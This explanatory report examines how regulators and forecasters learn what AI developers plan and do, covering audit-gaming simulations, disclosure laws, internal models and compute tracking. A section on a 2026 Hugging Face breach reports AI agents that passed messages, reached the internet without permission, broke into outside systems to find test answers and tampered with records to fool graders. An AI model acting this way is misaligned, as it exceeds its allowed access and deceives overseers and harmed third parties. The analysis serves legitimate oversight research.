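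In an audited round, the auditor compares the report with the true figure and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be due to chance. That threshold depends on the sample size. If the reported figure is about 50%, the margin of error is roughly 3 points with 1,000 cases and 10 points with 100, so a 5-point exaggeration raises an alarm only with the larger sample.

The table gives the average number of rounds that passed before the auditor detected the company, over 30 simulations.

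| Audit rule | Always adds 5 points | Adds 5 points and shrinks the sample | Adds 5 points only between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One audit** | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| **Every third round** | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| **Four random rounds, dates public** | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| **Four random rounds, dates secret** | 1.3 | Not tested | 2.1, if the company guesses the dates |
| **Every third round, with a minimum sample of 500** | 2.0 | 2.0 | Never |
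| **Two audits, then every round after a suspicious gap** | 4.0 | Never | Never |

No rule worked against everything. The minimum sample size caught companies that shrank their samples, but it would also flag an honest company with only 100 cases to report. The exaggeration in the small samples did trigger the rule that added audits after a suspicious gap, which increased the number of audited rounds from two to eight. That rule still never raised an alarm, because the gap stayed within the margin of error every time.

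Keeping audit dates secret made the biggest difference against a company that was honest only when it expected an audit. When the dates were public, the company escaped detection under every rule, even when the auditor chose them at random. When the auditor chose the dates at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulations.

Auditors also have to avoid accusing honest companies. Under the standard rule, an honest company with ordinary random errors had about a 5% chance of a false alarm in each audit, which adds up to almost 20% over four audits. A stricter rule cut this to 6.5% at most. But when a company reported the best of its five calculations, the stricter rule took 4.2 rounds to catch it instead of 2.7.

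The data are synthetic, and the simulation has no fines or profits, so Burnat and Davidson can't say which tricks a real company would choose or how common they are. Auditors can still use the simulation to test a rule before they adopt it. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a related problem. When an auditor adds noise to published statistics to protect people's privacy, it monitors some figures less closely than others, and a developer can exploit those gaps.

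### Rules that a company can beat by randomising

Some rules are easy to game even if the auditor checks constantly and measures everything correctly. Suppose a regulator requires a chatbot to refuse more than 75% of dangerous biology requests and more than 75% of hacking requests. A company has two models. Model A refuses 95% of the biology requests but only 60% of the hacking requests, while Model B does the reverse. Both fail. But if the company flips a coin to decide which model answers each request, the chatbot will refuse 77.5% of each type and pass. The company hasn't improved either model, and an attacker can keep repeating a question until the weaker model answers it.

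*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves when a regulator can rule this out. It assumes that the regulator sees only a model's outputs and wants to keep out every company that breaks the rule while admitting every company that follows it. The regulator charges an entry fee and uses test results to limit how much a company may earn in the market, so that companies that break the rule expect to lose money by entering. The regulator can achieve this separation if and only if every random mixture of failing results also fails, apart from a technical condition about borderline cases. Mathematicians call a set of results with these properties a credal set.

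A checklist usually doesn't meet this condition, because a company can pass every item by using a mixture of models that each fail different items. A minimum standard for the worst-served group of users has the same weakness.

The regulator in the example could fail the mixture too. But it would then have to fail an honest company whose only model refused 77.5% of both types of request, since the outputs would look the same. It could instead require the two refusal rates to average above 80%. Mixing can't beat that rule, because a mixture's average is never higher than its best model's. However, a model that refused every biology request but only 65% of hacking requests would now pass.

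Singh and colleagues also tested a regulator that had banned three specific patterns of results. A simulated company got a licence by mixing the three patterns equally, because its results didn't match any of them. When the regulator also banned mixtures of the patterns, the company didn't get a licence.

The theorem assumes that companies are rational and know how their own models perform. A regulator with more access could also avoid the problem by finding out which model answered each request and testing the models separately. Where regulators lack that access, a forecaster should expect companies to pass a checklist of this kind more often than their models' performance justifies.

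### Selective benchmark scores

AI developers already choose how to present their results on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, critics soon accused it of gaming the scores. Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him saying the team used different models for different benchmarks "to give better results".

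This is good evidence that someone at Meta deliberately chose versions that would score well, but weaker evidence that the company meant to deceive people, because Meta had said at launch that one of its best scores came from an experimental chat version. LeCun was also leaving the company, and he didn't say who had made the decision. He did say that Mark Zuckerberg was "really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved, which suggests that Zuckerberg hadn't approved it, though he may have been upset about the embarrassment instead. Ahmad Al-Dahle of Meta had earlier given a more innocent explanation for outsiders' trouble reproducing the results, which he attributed to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*.

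The evidence about intent is even weaker in OpenAI's case. In December 2024, the company announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. When the benchmark's creators, Epoch AI, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10%. The announced score was a poor predictor of how the released model would perform. But OpenAI had used more computing power and a different version of the model to get that score, so the lower result doesn't show that it had trained the model on the problems.

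Investigators could prove what Volkswagen intended because they had its internal emails and its guilty plea. Outsiders who compare benchmark scores usually have only a gap between them, and an honest company can produce a gap too. An auditor can still make selective reporting harder without proving intent by asking the developer to name the exact version and settings behind each score and to list the tests it ran but didn't publish.

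## What does the law make developers reveal?

A developer that can choose which benchmark scores to publish can also publish nothing. In theory, competition could still push companies to reveal almost everything without a law. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained this process, which economists now call unraveling, in separate papers in 1981.

Suppose every developer has tested how safe its model is, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer can prove its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. Outsiders start by assuming that a silent developer has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 then publishes its score so that outsiders don't assume it is average. Only developers below 50 are still silent, so outsiders lower their estimate to 25, and every developer above 25 publishes too. This continues until outsiders treat silence as proof of the worst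 possible score.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unraveling stops early if disclosure harms whoever discloses, for instance because competitors learn from it. Suppose publishing harms a developer as much as losing 10 points. A developer that scores 20 is left with the equivalent of 10 if it publishes. If it and everyone below it stay silent, outsiders assume each of them has the group's average score, which is also 10. So only developers that score above 20 publish. In this example the cut-off is always twice the loss from publishing, so nobody would publish if that loss were 50 points.

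Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can also stay silent when disclosure is free, if outsiders can't tell whether they have any evidence. Suppose a quarter of developers never ran the test. Developers that scored below about 33 can stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones. Half of the silent developers are untested and would have averaged 50, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Outsiders therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 33, so no developer with a lower score gains by publishing it.

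A full account of an AI developer's training run would help its competitors, and outsiders who see no study of a risk can't tell whether the company buried one or never did one. A law can let companies report to officials in confidence, so that disclosure helps competitors less. It can also require every company to run the tests, so that a company with no results to show has either hidden them or broken the law. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a law that makes companies report their risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for them rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly.

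### Duties in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws require frontier developers to disclose safety information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to bring it close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

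Both state laws put their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk, whatever the company's revenue. A Code of Practice explains how companies can comply, and the European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed it.

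The table draws mainly on the comparison by Kwon and Casper, and marks whether each item records the past or states a plan.

| What the developer supplies | California | New York | European Union | Past or plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Public, with changes published within 30 days | Public, with changes published within 30 days | To the Commission's AI Office | Plans |
| **Report on a new model** | Public by the time of release | Public by the time of release | Detailed report to the AI Office at release | Mostly past |
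| **Assessments of risk from internal use** | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary every three months | No separate regular report | Past |
| **Serious incidents** | To officials within 15 days | To officials within 72 hours | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Past |
| **Registration or notice** | None | Company registers every two years | Company notifies the Commission of a model it is developing | Past in New York, plans in the EU |
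| **Summary of training data** | None under SB 53 | None | Public | Past |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Most of these items would be more useful for checking compliance than for forecasting. A quarterly summary can reach officials almost three months after staff started using a model. Safety frameworks describe plans, but a company can change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish the change. The EU's notification, which the public doesn't see, is the only item officials receive about a particular model before it is finished. It can come this early because a developer usually knows well before a training run ends that the model will cross the threshold.

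Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating this requirement when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Fortune (2026). Someone trying to predict how strictly California will enforce the law may therefore not learn which cases it has considered.

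For a large developer, the maximum fine in the EU can be hundreds of times higher than in California or New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million. A developer that expected to lose tens of millions by reporting something might rationally risk a fine in California or New York, but probably not one in the EU.

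Most of what developers report to California stays within government, because the legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law. Officials may still share them with lawmakers, the governor or the federal government. The exemption should make companies more willing to be frank, but an independent auditor can't use a confidential summary to improve a forecast unless the company or the state shares it.

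Officials will also struggle to check what they receive. Kwon and Casper note that both state laws require summaries of risk assessments but not the underlying test data, and give officials no independent way to verify the summaries. If a company called a risk "low", officials would not know how thoroughly it had investigated before reaching that conclusion.

### Models that stay inside the company

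Both state laws cover internal use, but vaguely. In its framework, a developer must explain how it reviews risks before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A developer must publish its report on a new model only when it releases the model to others.

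The European position is less certain. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act covers most models that a company uses internally, because connecting a model to the company's own tools and data counts as placing it on the market. But they think the AI Office would learn little about such a model in practice. The detailed report is due at market release, so for an internal model officials would mainly receive the company's general description of its procedures.

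Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem that makes these gaps hard to close. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers an activity, then demands information about it, checks compliance and enforces the rules. But whether a law covers an internal AI model may depend on how much computing power went into it, what it can do and how staff use it. Only the company has those facts, and the regulator can't demand them until it has shown that the law applies.

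The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, so officials would have to know whom to ask. The bill would also ban companies from deploying a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only once the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could use a powerful model internally for years without complying, and officials might find out only if an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

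Large developers must identify themselves to New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, so officials will know which companies to question. But the state's register won't list the models each company uses internally or describe their capabilities. A right to ask questions is more useful for shallow secrets, where outsiders know that something is being withheld, than for deep ones, such as a model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

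Internal models also change between reports. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on company code and connecting it to new tools. By March, the model may be able to do much more than it could in January. If the company's own criteria treat each change as minor, it may not have to report any of them before the next quarterly summary. The EU's Code requires a new assessment when the company has reasonable grounds to think its old safety argument no longer holds, but the company decides whether it has such grounds.

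### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a model of this kind. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it already sold, and a more capable model it had not released. Agents running on both models broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July to find the answers to the test. The timeline comes mainly from a technical report OpenAI published later that summer.

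| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| **Around 26 May** | An internal OpenAI team saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission |
| **27 June** | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue |
| **5–6 July** | OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal server, took it offline and told the software's maker about the flaw |
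| **16 July** | Hugging Face announced that unknown AI agents had attacked it |
| **17 July** | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| **19–20 July** | OpenAI investigated a new alert, realised its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face |
| **21 July** | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. European officials said OpenAI had told them about the incident before telling the public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

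On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Six days later, Paganini (2026) summarised a Reuters report that the company had noticed it only well after Hugging Face contained the attack. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's alert came from inside the company, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. But people who read only the first account could easily have thought that OpenAI caught the attack before anyone else.

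OpenAI also changed its description of the unreleased model. On 21 July it called the model "pre-release", but on 28 July it said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The difference matters to forecasters because a pre-release model suggests that a product with similar abilities may soon be on sale, whereas a research prototype is weaker evidence about the next launch.

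The incident was also wider than it first appeared. In the same update, OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four other services. The technical report then described the warnings from May and June, and acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a timeline that OpenAI presented at a security conference in August, which changed the date of its first contact with Hugging Face from 17 July to 16 July.

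An honest investigation would produce some of these changes. OpenAI needed time to work out what thousands of automated actions had done, and waiting for a complete account would have left other companies uninformed for longer. But outsiders were frustrated by how little OpenAI published. On 29 July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short update.

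Even the later reports left gaps. According to the news site Mission Local, outside investigators agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. The signals from May fell outside that period, so outsiders depend on OpenAI's own account to judge whether it should have acted sooner.

Unraveling helps explain why OpenAI disclosed the attack when it did. Hugging Face had already announced it, so everyone knew that somebody's agents were responsible, and investigators might well have traced them to OpenAI. But nobody outside OpenAI had reason to ask about the events of May and June, so the company could stay silent about them without anyone inferring anything from its silence, as in Dye's model. OpenAI described those events only after the attack had prompted an investigation.

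### Why the attack wasn't reportable in California

California's law, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena explain that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from an injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the financial damage was limited.

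The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and must show that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it wasn't clear whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI later found that models had sometimes tampered with their records to fool the automated graders, so the evidence of deception is now stronger. The attack also went far beyond what the test was meant to measure. But it would still be hard to prove that an attack with little lasting damage had made a catastrophe more likely.

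Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need a report to find out whether these conditions hold. A company must report an incident only if it meets the conditions, so the definition is circular in the same way as the rules on internal deployment.

A broader definition wouldn't have brought the news much sooner. If the incident had counted and the reporting period had begun on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August under California's 15-day limit, or until 23 July under New York's 72-hour limit, but it told the public on 21 July. The report could also have been very short, since the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. The law could have made more difference in May or June if it had required OpenAI to report agents that got past their restrictions, even if they hadn't yet harmed anyone.

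OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Requests and subpoenas in 2026

The EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and European officials had difficulty getting access. They could ask Anthropic to cooperate but couldn't yet compel it to.

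Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, order access to a model, require safety measures, fine a company and take a model off the European market. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees can reach, and the Commission can make the company switch off logging that would show what the Commission's testers are doing. That should make it harder for a company to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars. In urgent cases, the Commission can block a model before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of a violation. But the Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings before fining it.

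The Commission soon used the mildest of these powers, a request for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests went out on 24 August. The legal site Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that companies had received them.

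Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the requests required about 10 companies with the most advanced models to answer questions about safety, and about 20 others to answer questions about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The safety questions covered how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks the 3% fine. The questions mostly concern existing practices, but an answer about monitoring could also show officials which problems a company is likely to miss.

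On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents they had had and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had been filing reports but that the Commission still had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report doesn't reveal incidents that the company hasn't noticed.

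The Commission may not have had clear authority over the tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models that are already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market. If courts accept this reading, the Commission would gain authority over a test only after a model had escaped.

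The Commission may soon open formal investigations. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, but the Commission said it had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office is short of staff, companies can expect it to follow up fewer of their answers.

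The United States has no equivalent federal AI law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies that may have misled or harmed consumers. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry begun that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Consumer protection law doesn't depend on how much computing power a company used or whether an incident was "critical", so the FTC can avoid some of the disputes that delay an AI regulator. But it has to connect its questions to consumers, which is easier for a product on sale than for a research prototype. The public also may not see the documents unless the agency brings a case.

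### Disclosure before and during training

Officials can find out what a company did by requesting information after an incident, but to anticipate its next decision, they need to know what it is planning. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for companies to report planned as well as ongoing training of very large models. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required them to file reports every quarter, including their plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

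California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety plan before training and undergo outside audits every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, but a duty that starts before training would at least have applied to a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

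Kolt and colleagues propose that developers tell governments about upcoming training runs, which would restore some of this early warning. Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on release and more on models the public can't use. They suggest reports on a regular schedule, so that companies wouldn't be pushed to rush their assessments before a launch. After an incident, a company could send a short notice immediately and the details once its staff have contained the damage. Companies could also pool anonymous reports, so that a developer wouldn't suffer for finding more problems than its competitors.

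Lawmakers would still have to decide what triggers a report. Kwon and Casper describe two options. The trigger could be how a company uses a model, for example whether it relies on the model for important work or lets it reach sensitive systems. This would capture the risky uses, but officials would depend on the company to describe them honestly. The trigger could also be a fixed amount of computing power used to run a model. That is easier to check, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. A combination might work best, in which a company must first report when it reaches the computing threshold, and how much it must disclose depends on how the model is actually used.

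Early disclosure is risky because competitors could learn a lot from a leaked training plan, so confidentiality matters more for plans than for old test results. Officials also need to be able to share the information with people who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, since the federal government usually takes the lead on threats to national security.

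Plans also change for good reasons, so a law could punish only false statements and require a company to file a correction when its plan changes. If the law punished every departure from a filed plan, companies would write vague plans to avoid punishment. Suppose a developer says in January that it will start a large training run in March, then reports in February that the run will start in May. Officials would learn about the delay before the original date, and after several such filings they would know roughly how much to trust the company's dates.

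## What can outsiders learn without the developer's cooperation?

If developers had to file their training plans, officials would want to compare the plans with evidence from elsewhere. Some of that evidence already exists, because a developer needs enormous buildings, chips from a few suppliers, investors' money and thousands of staff, and it can't fully control what outsiders learn from these. Outsiders who spot a half-built data centre can learn about new computing power two years in advance, but they may learn the reasons for a decision from a court file long after anyone could have influenced it.

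### Satellite images, permits and chip sales

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group finds large AI data centres and estimates their capacity. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so most large sites have rows of chillers or cooling towers beside the buildings or on the roofs. Researchers count the cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate how much heat they can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A calculation from the cooling water flow stated in a permit gives about 212 megawatts.

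The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated the site's power at 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Air quality permits give a second estimate of a data centre's power use, sometimes before construction starts. A data centre normally needs one because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the permit lists the generators and their power. But some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they use at their peak, and companies change their plans after getting a permit.

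According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), large sites take 1 to 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction starts. Some forecasts extend further ahead. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* predicts that two more buildings will open in 2028, because Google has cleared enough land for them. That land was still empty in May 2026, so the forecast depends on the assumption that Google will build there.

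The dates are less reliable than the sizes. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would pass 1 GW in July 2026. Its later estimates imply a date around the start of November instead. Two of the buildings looked finished from above in March, but Oracle, which owns the chips, said in late April that only 200 MW was running, about as much as the first two buildings use. Two versions of Epoch AI's report *OpenAI Stargate* put the site's capacity at 0.3 GW and 0.6 GW, though both estimate that four buildings were operating.

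Chip sales usually give less warning, since Epoch AI assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. Google could use these chips for its own models or rent them to a competitor. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* notes that Anthropic, one such competitor, plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud.

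### From a building's power to a training run

Outsiders can use a data center's power capacity to estimate how large a training run it could support. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the site's eight buildings supply 824 MW to computing equipment. The table shows the largest training run the site could complete in 90 days with that much power, assuming all the chips are Nvidia B200s.

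| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Power for computing** | 8 buildings × 103 MW | 824 MW |
| **Number of chips** | 824 MW ÷ about 2.1 kilowatts per chip | Roughly 400,000 |
| **Peak speed** | 400,000 chips × 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 2 × 10²¹ operations a second |
| **90-day training run** | Peak speed × 90 days × 15–35% | 2.3–5.4 × 10²⁷ operations |

Each chip uses about 1.2 kilowatts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server, networking and other computing equipment. The last step allows for the time chips spend waiting for data or for other chips. The range of 15% to 35% comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), which uses it for pretraining at two Chinese developers. OpenAI has newer chips and might do better.

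Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. An error that large in either direction would widen the range for the training run to between 1.7 and 7.6 × 10²⁷ operations. The power estimate for Abilene is probably more accurate than that. OpenAI's supplier, Oracle, told investors in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, which is exactly 103 MW each, so outsiders could learn this without any disclosure from OpenAI.

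But even a perfect estimate would show only what OpenAI could do with the site. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released. An outsider who assumed that all of that spending went to final runs would have overestimated their cost about tenfold. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese developers, so it varies too much for a standard correction to work.

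Satellite images can't show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, or whether a company has linked several sites for a single training run. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in 2026, no data center had to stop running or look different.

Outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre, because developers rent much of their computing power under secret agreements. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, so searching for its data centres would be pointless. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database is more likely to miss sites that are small, outside the United States or cooled by equipment that isn't visible from above.

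### What suppliers could report

Governments could learn more by requiring reports from the companies that supply computing power. A chip maker knows who bought its chips and when it shipped them. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is renting and how much power and network traffic those chips use. Pretraining keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, while demand from users rises and falls during the day, so a provider could often tell pretraining from serving users without reading the customer's data. Reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does when serving users.

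President Biden's 2023 executive order told owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total capacity. The order covered clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, about a twentieth of Abilene's peak speed. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The department had not finalised that rule either when President Trump revoked the order.

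If suppliers of computing power reported their contracts to officials, they could give months of warning before a training run, and their usage data could show that it had started. But these reports would be more useful for some developers than for others. Google designs its own chips and owns many of its data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, so officials would have to combine several suppliers' reports to see its total. Some of those suppliers also compete with Anthropic, so it has a reason to reveal as little as possible to them.

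Anthropic doubts that outsiders could easily verify a pause in AI development. In a 2026 post quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, the company wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". The data centre that hosts a training run is harder to conceal than the run itself.

Any reporting rule also needs a threshold, and a fixed one becomes less useful over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. That is well below the threshold in the California and New York laws and barely above the European one. The largest sites are also growing. Abilene could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two to four days, so the state threshold no longer distinguishes a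 developer's most ambitious projects from its ordinary ones.

California's threshold also accounts poorly for computing power used after pretraining. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing power a model uses to answer questions. A developer could therefore improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer, while staying below the threshold. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, so a month of it adds fewer operations to the total than a month of pretraining on the same machines.

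A developer can also learn from a competitor's model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, which could have saved MiniMax some expensive experiments. A low total of computing operations is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

### Share-offering documents

Financial records can show what a company has agreed to pay for, which is slightly better evidence of what it has decided to do than information about what it could do. By December 2026, several AI developers had published share-offering documents. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January, according to China Innovation Watch (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Anthropic in November.

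OpenAI's finances are still harder to see. It submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing in June (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). In *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), The Paypers expects OpenAI to list in 2027 at the earliest. Google and Meta have been public companies for years, but they report much of their AI spending together with the costs of their other businesses.

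A prospectus can confirm or correct earlier estimates. Before Anthropic's filing, Epoch AI used company projections from press reports, which put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion. The actual figure was $4.6 billion. The filing also showed that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

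Outsiders can use reported spending and commitments to forecast what a developer will do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that this spending quadruples each year. At that rate, it would spend about $100 billion over the following four quarters. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic had committed to $69.8 billion of purchases and leases over roughly the same period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If both figures are right, Anthropic will either sign more contracts soon or increase its spending more slowly.

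Anthropic's total commitments are much larger but less certain. The Tech Portal gives $895.4 billion, based on the amended filing of 2 November. The New York Times had earlier counted $807 billion, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of the contracts depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver, so the company may spend less. It must pay for others even if it doesn't use the capacity.

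Suppliers and competitors can also reveal a developer's contracts before the developer does. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that one competitor's prospectus had disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract while Anthropic's own filing was still confidential.

Outsiders may learn more about a developer's strategy from the text of its prospectus than from the accounts. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. This is his interpretation, and companies have reasons to exaggerate both their ambitions and their risks in a prospectus, because the ambitions might attract investors and listing a risk makes it harder for investors to sue later. Still, the apparent plan to automate research helps an auditor decide what to watch.

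A company's filings can disclose things that its other statements leave out. On 1 September, Anthropic announced that it had paused some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning after its agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Its October prospectus disclosed that it had also delayed pretraining a new model in order to protect its model weights and trade secrets from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Someone who knew only about the pauses would have underestimated how much security problems were affecting the company's next model.

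Timing limits what outsiders can do with such documents. Anthropic submitted its first draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, but the public couldn't read a version until 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). As a listed company, Anthropic must now report every quarter. Forecasters will get regular figures, but each report will mostly describe a quarter that has already ended.

### Court records

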